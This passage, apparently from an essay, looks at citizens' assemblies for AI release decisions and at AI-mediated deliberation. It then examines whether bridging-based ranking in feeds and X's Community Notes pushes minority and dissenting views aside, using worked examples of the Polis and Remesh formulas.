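At L4, a preset condition automatically starts a binding process. If the organiser knows that a new model will trigger a deliberation, it can recruit members and prepare briefings before the model is ready, and nobody spends weeks arguing over whether to hold one. An assembly could also write rules for emergencies in advance and leave staff to apply them. Members would still need time to learn and deliberate, so the company would have to start the deliberation before its tests were complete or delay the release.

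Ovadya and his co-authors cite the Oversight Board as their example of L4 in practice, and in 2025 they gave none for AI policy. The AI & Democracy Foundation was still seeking L4 commitments from AI companies in 2026, so there is no trial to show whether an automatically triggered assembly could keep up with AI.

Ovadya and colleagues also answer an accelerationist critic, who fears that democratic processes would hold back AI and leave democracies weaker than their rivals. They reply that slowness is not inevitable if people invest in better processes, that governing AI democratically puts into practice the values the critic wants to protect, and that good regulation may speed up innovation. These replies don't help a company that expects a competitor to release first. With releases two or three months apart, a three-month wait could leave it a generation of models behind. Ovadya's 2021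 suggestion that several platforms bind themselves to one assembly would reduce the disadvantage, but only among the companies that joined.

### Where expertise is needed

The technocratic critique is that AI is too complex for ordinary people to govern. Ovadya and colleagues agree that non-experts should not make technical decisions, just as they should not diagnose patients. But they argue that many decisions about AI depend heavily on values, and that citizens' assemblies have handled similarly complex problems with teaching and expert advice. They think the public may be the right group to decide, for example, what safety threshold a model must meet before release, though that decision is hard to classify as either technical or value-based.

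GPT-6 Astra was OpenAI's first model with critical cybersecurity capability, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*, and selected customers received it before the general public. Specialists can test how much such a model would help an attacker and how often its safeguards would fail. But security engineers have no special authority on the value judgments in a release decision, such as who should get access first and how much extra risk to hospitals and power stations is acceptable in return for faster software repair.

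Setting the threshold involves both technical and value judgements. Testers might offer an assembly two settings for a safeguard on biology questions. The strict one would block 99% of dangerous requests and wrongly refuse 5% of legitimate ones, while the looser one would block 95% and wrongly refuse 1%. Members could choose sensibly between these, but they could not check the figures or tell whether the testers had left out a better setting. Companies already have to weigh such errors. After releasing Fable 5, Anthropic changed its biology safeguards to reduce false positives. If experts' estimates of the danger differ tenfold, choosing between them takes technical judgement and a view about how cautious to be.

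An assembly could reasonably decide how much risk is acceptable and which mistakes are worse, and leave the measurement to specialists. At L2 or above, though, somebody has to turn "a low risk of serious harm" into a test that a model can pass or fail, and whoever writes it can make it stricter or looser than the members intended. Asking the members to approve the finished test would help but take more time.

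### AI as a mediator

Ovadya hopes AI can make deliberation larger and faster. *Deliberative Technology for Alignment* (Konya, Turan and colleagues, 2023), which he co-wrote, suggests that deliberative systems might improve as AI does, so that stronger AI would also bring better ways of governing it.

The best-known attempt is the Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Participants write down their opinions, and a language model drafts several statements that the group might endorse. A second model predicts how each participant would rank the drafts, and a voting rule combines the predicted rankings to select one. Participants then criticise the selected draft, and the system revises it. In a large British study, people rated its statements above those of human mediators.

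The machine does only part of an assembly's work. Ovadya and colleagues, one of whom helped to build it, note that it neither recruits a representative group nor teaches participants about the subject. Participants never speak to one another directly, and the statements are not policies that a company could apply. People may also be able to sway the result by misstating or exaggerating their opinions. Tessler and Evans (2026), who helped develop the machine, think in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* that it could ease the trade-off between wide participation, serious discussion and political equality. They still see a need for empirical, technical and theoretical advances.

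Evidence on scale is more encouraging than evidence on speed. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position: AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale*, argue that AI can summarise, translate and moderate thousands of contributions at little extra cost per person. They cite an experiment in which AI-suggested rewording improved conversations between political opponents without shifting their policy views, and another in which recommending comments to users increased participation. But they conclude only that the components can work in carefully designed settings. AI summaries tend to under-represent minority views, and language models perform worse outside English. In a global assembly, the tools could therefore work worst for the people who are already hardest to include. Enríquez and colleagues call deliberation "inherently slow", because people need time to understand one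 another and reconsider.

*Habermolt* (2026) addresses the same bottleneck. AI speeds up mediation, but participants must still read, write and come back as the discussion develops. The paper proposes letting AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf, whereas Enríquez and colleagues want AI to support citizens without replacing them. Ovadya described a milder version in 2024, in which people vote on a few proposals and a model predicts how they would vote on the rest. He warned that biased models make this dangerous, and that neither AI nor assemblies can fully overcome limits on time and attention.

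Spada and Peixoto point out that AI does not yet solve the problem of people refusing to take part, and they leave open whether AI agents might. An agent could represent someone who would never attend, and it could finish in minutes. But it would have to work from the person's current views, and the case for an assembly is that people often change their views after hearing the evidence and each other.

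## Does bridging push minority and dissenting views aside?

Bridging-based ranking demotes posts that anger one side of a divide, including some that protest real injustice. Clyde (2022) criticized Ovadya by name on this point in *Algorithmic Systems Designed to Reduce Polarization Could Hurt Democracy, Not Help It*.

Clyde assumes that no metric can capture understanding. He admires citizens' assemblies because their members leave with opinions they have thought through and can stand behind, and he regards any narrowing of differences as secondary. Someone who scrolls past a post that both parties liked hasn't thought an opinion through in this way. He adds that a system that optimises a bridging score will penalise pluralism, because disagreement lowers the score, and he asks whether climate campaigners would have to soften their warnings. He also holds that extremes are sometimes "good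 and necessary to move society forward", so a society that filters them out loses something it needs.

The point about understanding is true but does little to weaken Ovadya's case. He only needs to show that rewarding bridging is better than rewarding hostility, and Clyde agrees with him that engagement-based ranking is bad for democracy. The argument about pluralism is more serious, and whether it succeeds depends on what the bridging score measures and how much weight that score gets.

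Ovadya replied in May 2022 that some of the criticism might not apply to his revised proposal. His argument that no ranking is neutral also means Clyde cannot simply ask for a neutral feed. But he concedes that heavy-handed bridging might "hamper necessary activism". He wants research on how to tell constructive from destructive conflict, and thinks the difference may show up in how users interact. Ideally, he would have an assembly choose the goal. He therefore accepts Clyde's main worry but leaves the solution to later work. The assembly is also a weak safeguard for minorities, since a group that is a tenth of the population would hold about a tenth of the seats.

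### What the formulas reward

Most bridging systems use diverse approval, which scores an item by how well it does in each of several groups that tend to disagree. In *The Structure of Bridging*, Blair, de Raaij and colleagues compare the formulas used by Polis and Remesh, two platforms where people submit comments and vote on each other's. Polis sorts users into groups by their votes and multiplies the groups' approval rates. Remesh usually starts with known groups, such as Israelis and Palestinians, and uses the lowest group approval rate as the score.

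Suppose a platform has a majority group of 900 users and a minority group of 100, and must rank three posts.

| Post | Majority approval | Minority approval | Overall approval | Product (Polis) | Minimum (Remesh) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared statement | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| Minority grievance | 20% | 95% | 27.5% | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| Majority-only claim | 90% | 10% | 82% | 0.09 | 0.10 |

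A ranking by overall approval puts the majority's claim first and the grievance last. Both bridging formulas rank the grievance above the majority's claim, because they give each group's approval rate equal weight, whatever the group's size. This benefits minorities, which Clyde's article overlooks. But both formulas also rank the grievance below the shared statement, and a feed has limited room. If users supply enough statements that 60% of everyone approves of, the grievance never reaches the top.

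A minority with an urgent complaint does better under the Polis formula, which multiplies the groups' levels of support, than under the minimum. If minority support for the grievance fell from 95% to 20%, its score would drop from 0.19 to 0.04 under the Polis formula but stay at 0.20 under the minimum.

Agreement can also be trivial. *Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere* (Revel, Milli and colleagues, 2025) describes an imaginary site for fans of two rival basketball teams, the Celtics and the Knicks. The only posts that interest both groups of fans are about Kadeem Allen, who once played for both teams, so bridging fills the site with posts about him.

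Overall approval is also a poor approximation of how platforms rank posts now. Engagement-based ranking counts angry comments as well as likes, so a grievance that infuriates the majority may spread widely. Bridging would take that advantage away from activists and others who use outrage to get attention.

### Controversial topics

*Bridging in Social Media Feeds Censors Controversial Topics* is the best evidence that bridging pushes minority and dissenting views aside at scale. Luke Thorburn, who wrote it with Milli and other colleagues, has also worked with Ovadya on bridging. The paper analysed 70 million web addresses shared on Facebook and found that a simple form of bridging could raise the quality of the websites near the top of the ranking, but could also push down links about controversial topics. "Censors" is too strong, since a lower-ranked link is still available, but most people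 never scroll far enough to see it.

The gain in quality fits earlier evidence. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024) cites a 2020 internal Facebook study that found that content engaging a politically diverse audience tended to be of much higher quality. Signs of quality included less engagement with bullying comments and more respectful language. A platform that stopped using bridging in order to protect controversial subjects would lose this benefit.

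Milli and colleagues suggest making bridging topic-aware. A platform could, for example, compare posts about abortion only with other posts about abortion. If the most bridging abortion post scored 0.15 and the most bridging gardening post scored 0.60, each would still rank first in its own topic. Someone would still have to decide how much of the feed each topic gets, and dissenters' posts could still rank low within a topic.

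Revel and colleagues, most of them at Meta, propose a fix that protects people rather than topics. It uses justified representation, a rule from the theory of committee elections. Suppose a platform has 1,000 users and ten places at the top of the feed, one for every 100 users. Under the rule, whenever 100 or more users all approve of the same post, at least one of them must approve of something in the top ten.

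In the example above, 275 users approve of the grievance. Suppose the top ten are all shared statements that appeal to the same 600 users, and that liking them is unrelated to approving of the grievance. Then 40% of the 275, or 110 users, approve of the grievance and like nothing in the top ten. That exceeds 100, so the platform must change the list, and including the grievance would be enough.

Revel and colleagues tested the rule on comments about campus protests that Americans wrote on Remesh in 2024, choosing the top eight comments for each question. When they ranked comments by diverse approval alone, 15% of participants approved of none of the eight. Adding the rule cut this to 4% and barely lowered the bridging scores. Ranking by popularity left out 18%, so bridging alone was already slightly more inclusive than counting approvals. The researchers re-ranked old comments and inferred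 some approvals, and users of a live platform might react differently.

### Minorities inside a group

Diverse approval protects only the groups that its formula counts separately. Suppose 40 of the 900 majority users share a disability, and 95% of those 40 support a complaint about it, along with 20% of everyone else. This complaint gets a product score of about 0.05, below even the majority-only claim, because the formula counts the 40 as part of the majority. The minority grievance had the same pattern of support but a product score of 0.19. A post that all 40 reject can still win 60% of the majority and score as well as the shared statement.

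Justified representation might not help them either. If 40% of the complaint's 230 supporters like nothing in the top ten, that makes 92 users, just under the 100 needed.

Blair and colleagues make this criticism more generally. They credit Ovadya with the idea of bridging but object to measuring it with a single division into groups. They tested Polis's method on votes from a study of the 2007 French presidential election, in which 2,836 people could approve of as many of the 12 candidates as they liked. François Bayrou, a centrist, was approved by 47% of voters and drew support from across the spectrum. But Polis's method ranked him 11th because of how it had sorted voters into groups.

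Their remedy scores a post by taking another statement, splitting users into those who approve of that statement and those who do not, and measuring how well the post does in both groups. It repeats this for every other statement and averages the results. In one version, a post scores well if many people approve of it and those people disagree with each other about many other things. Two versions of the new measure rank Bayrou first.

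The new measures are also less affected by missing votes. Participants in a typical Polis discussion cast only about 15% of the possible votes. When Blair and colleagues hid most of the French votes in a way that imitated Polis, the Polis ranking could end up closer to the reverse of the true ranking than to the true ranking itself, while the rankings from the new measures stayed stable.

This makes the score less arbitrary but does not guarantee small groups much influence. The 40 users get a dividing line of their own only if somebody posts a statement that separates them from the rest. If one statement in 50 does so, that line contributes a fiftieth of the average. Blair and colleagues suggest giving substantial statements more weight than platitudes, with help from moderators or language models, but then which divisions matter depends on the moderators or models.

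### Community Notes that nobody sees

X's Community Notes is the best-known working example of bridging, and Ovadya cited its pilot, Birdwatch, as promising. Contributors write short notes that correct or add context to posts, and other contributors rate the notes. X shows a note to everyone only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful.

Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe the method, which places raters and notes along a continuous scale instead of sorting them into groups. It predicts each rating with this sum:

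rating = overall average + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's position × note's position)

If raters on the left find a note helpful and raters on the right don't, the last term accounts for most of the pattern, and the note's helpfulness term stays low. X decides whether to publish a note mainly by whether its helpfulness term reaches about 0.40.

*Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) reports that around 10% of notes are published, that this share is declining, and that accurate notes on politically sensitive subjects often go unpublished. Some unpublished notes are bad, so a low share does not by itself show suppression. But a study of 13 countries by Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, cited by Andreou and Sirivianos in *Two Fault Lines* (2026), found that the system moderates polarising content too little around elections. That fits what Milli and colleagues found on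 Facebook.

X's scale has only one dimension, which in practice is mostly left against right. Andreou and Sirivianos analysed 212.9 million ratings of 2.33 million notes and found a second, largely independent division, which they interpret as trust in institutions such as health agencies and mainstream news. Among notes that had at least 100 ratings and barely divided left from right, X had published 71.5% of those that also caused little disagreement on the second dimension, and 11.7% of those that caused the most. X's model treats the most divisive of these notes as having modest appeal and doesn't record that people at one end of the second dimension found them helpful.

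They recommend a model with more than one dimension but leave open whether X should publish these notes. If X required support from both sides of both divides, it might publish even fewer notes about public health. If it required support across only one divide, it would publish more notes that a large part of the public distrusts.

Speakers of small languages have a different problem. Andreou and Sirivianos found that X publishes fewer notes in the smallest language communities mainly because those notes get too few ratings. When they compared notes with similar numbers of ratings, the publication rate for Greek rose from 7.76% to 11.68%, above the global rate of 10.85%. Only Hindi stayed below the global rate. The remedy is to recruit more raters, since a better formula would do little.

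Contributors who hold minority views may also feel pressure to conform. Alimohammadi and colleagues argue in a 2026 paper, cited by Andreou and Sirivianos, that moderation by consensus pushes minority raters towards the majority view. They would instead weight raters by their proven reliability. X adds to this pressure by requiring new contributors to build a record of ratings that match the eventual outcome before they can write notes. X could drop that requirement without changing the bridging formula.

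### Letting users choose

A libertarian would avoid all these design problems by letting each user pick a ranking. Ovadya raises this alternative and says he would enjoy having that control. The political scientist Francis Fukuyama and colleagues proposed the best-known version, "middleware", in 2021, before Ovadya's bridging report, as a remedy for the power of platforms. Under middleware, outside companies rank posts for a platform.

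Supporters of middleware admit that it might split American politics further by helping people find voices that echo their own, but they accept the risk because they consider concentrated platform power more dangerous. Ovadya replies that division has proved at least as dangerous in the United States, and that an assembly could take power away from platforms without adding to division. He would let users choose among rankings as long as each one met a minimum standard by giving bridging substantial weight. He compares this to letting people buy any car that meets safety rules.

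The car comparison works if divisive feeds harm people who never chose them, which is plausible. It works less well for a minority whose complaints bridging has buried, because the minimum standard would apply to every feed they could choose. User choice alone would solve only part of their problem, since they could pick a feed full of their own group's concerns but the majority would have no reason to pick it too. In the worked example, bridging gives the grievance a better chance of reaching the majority than overall approval does. A platform could reasonably show people everything from accounts they follow and use bridging only to recommend posts from other accounts.

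### Rights and open conflict

Clyde also argues that democracy rests on rights and limits on power, which a score cannot represent. People keep their right to speak even when most others dislike what they say. He warns that a system whose decisions cannot be explained could violate minorities' rights without anyone being able to show it.

Treating rights as limits on what the system may do can answer part of this objection. Justified representation works this way, since the platform seeks the highest bridging score only among lists that satisfy the rule. But the rule protects only groups above a certain size, and it counts a whole group as represented when one member likes one post. A right belongs to each person, so Clyde would be correct to say this falls short.

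Agonistic theorists, who regard conflict between opponents as a permanent and healthy part of democracy, object more broadly to any politics that seeks consensus. Farrell and Han's defence of parties and movements is similar in some ways. Supporters of bridging answer that they also want to make room for conflict. Konya, Thorburn and colleagues (2025), in *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground*, quote a definition of bridging that includes making room for "productive conflict". Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, draw on agonistic theory and say they want to make conflict constructive without enforcing agreement. But diverse approval does not measure whether conflict is constructive, because a justified accusation and a gratuitous insult can win the same approval from the same people.

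Community Notes offers some evidence that bridging does not silence disagreement. In *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*, Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026) compared contributors before and after February 2022, when the system switched from majority rule to bridging. Contributors divided less neatly into two camps, but the share of negative interactions between them rose from 32% to 39%. People kept disagreeing, but less often along party lines. The system was growing and changing in other ways at the time, so bridging may not have caused either shift.

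Stray and colleagues ran a randomised experiment, which is better evidence of cause. Over six months around the 2024 election, they used a browser extension to show 9,386 Americans either their normal Facebook, Reddit and X feeds or one of five alternatives. Taken together, the alternatives reduced hostility between parties by 0.027 standard deviations, or about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale of how much warmer people feel towards their own party than the other.

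The version closest to Ovadya's proposal replaced political posts with other political posts that a language model predicted both Republicans and Democrats would value. This kept politics in the feed, which avoids the problem Milli and colleagues found. But neither this change nor moving up posts that showed qualities such as compassion and reasoning had a statistically significant effect on its own. When the researchers also moved down insults, identity attacks and moral outrage, hostility fell by a significant 0.042 standard deviations.

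Protest often expresses moral outrage, so Clyde has particular reason to fear the bridging method with the clearest benefit, which penalises such outrage. The reported results don't show whether minority causes lost attention, and the difference between the versions with and without the penalty could be due to chance. Another alternative, which added news from reliable outlets across the political spectrum, did just as well without penalising outrage. It reduced hostility by 0.044 standard deviations, though participants reported somewhat worse experiences on the platforms.
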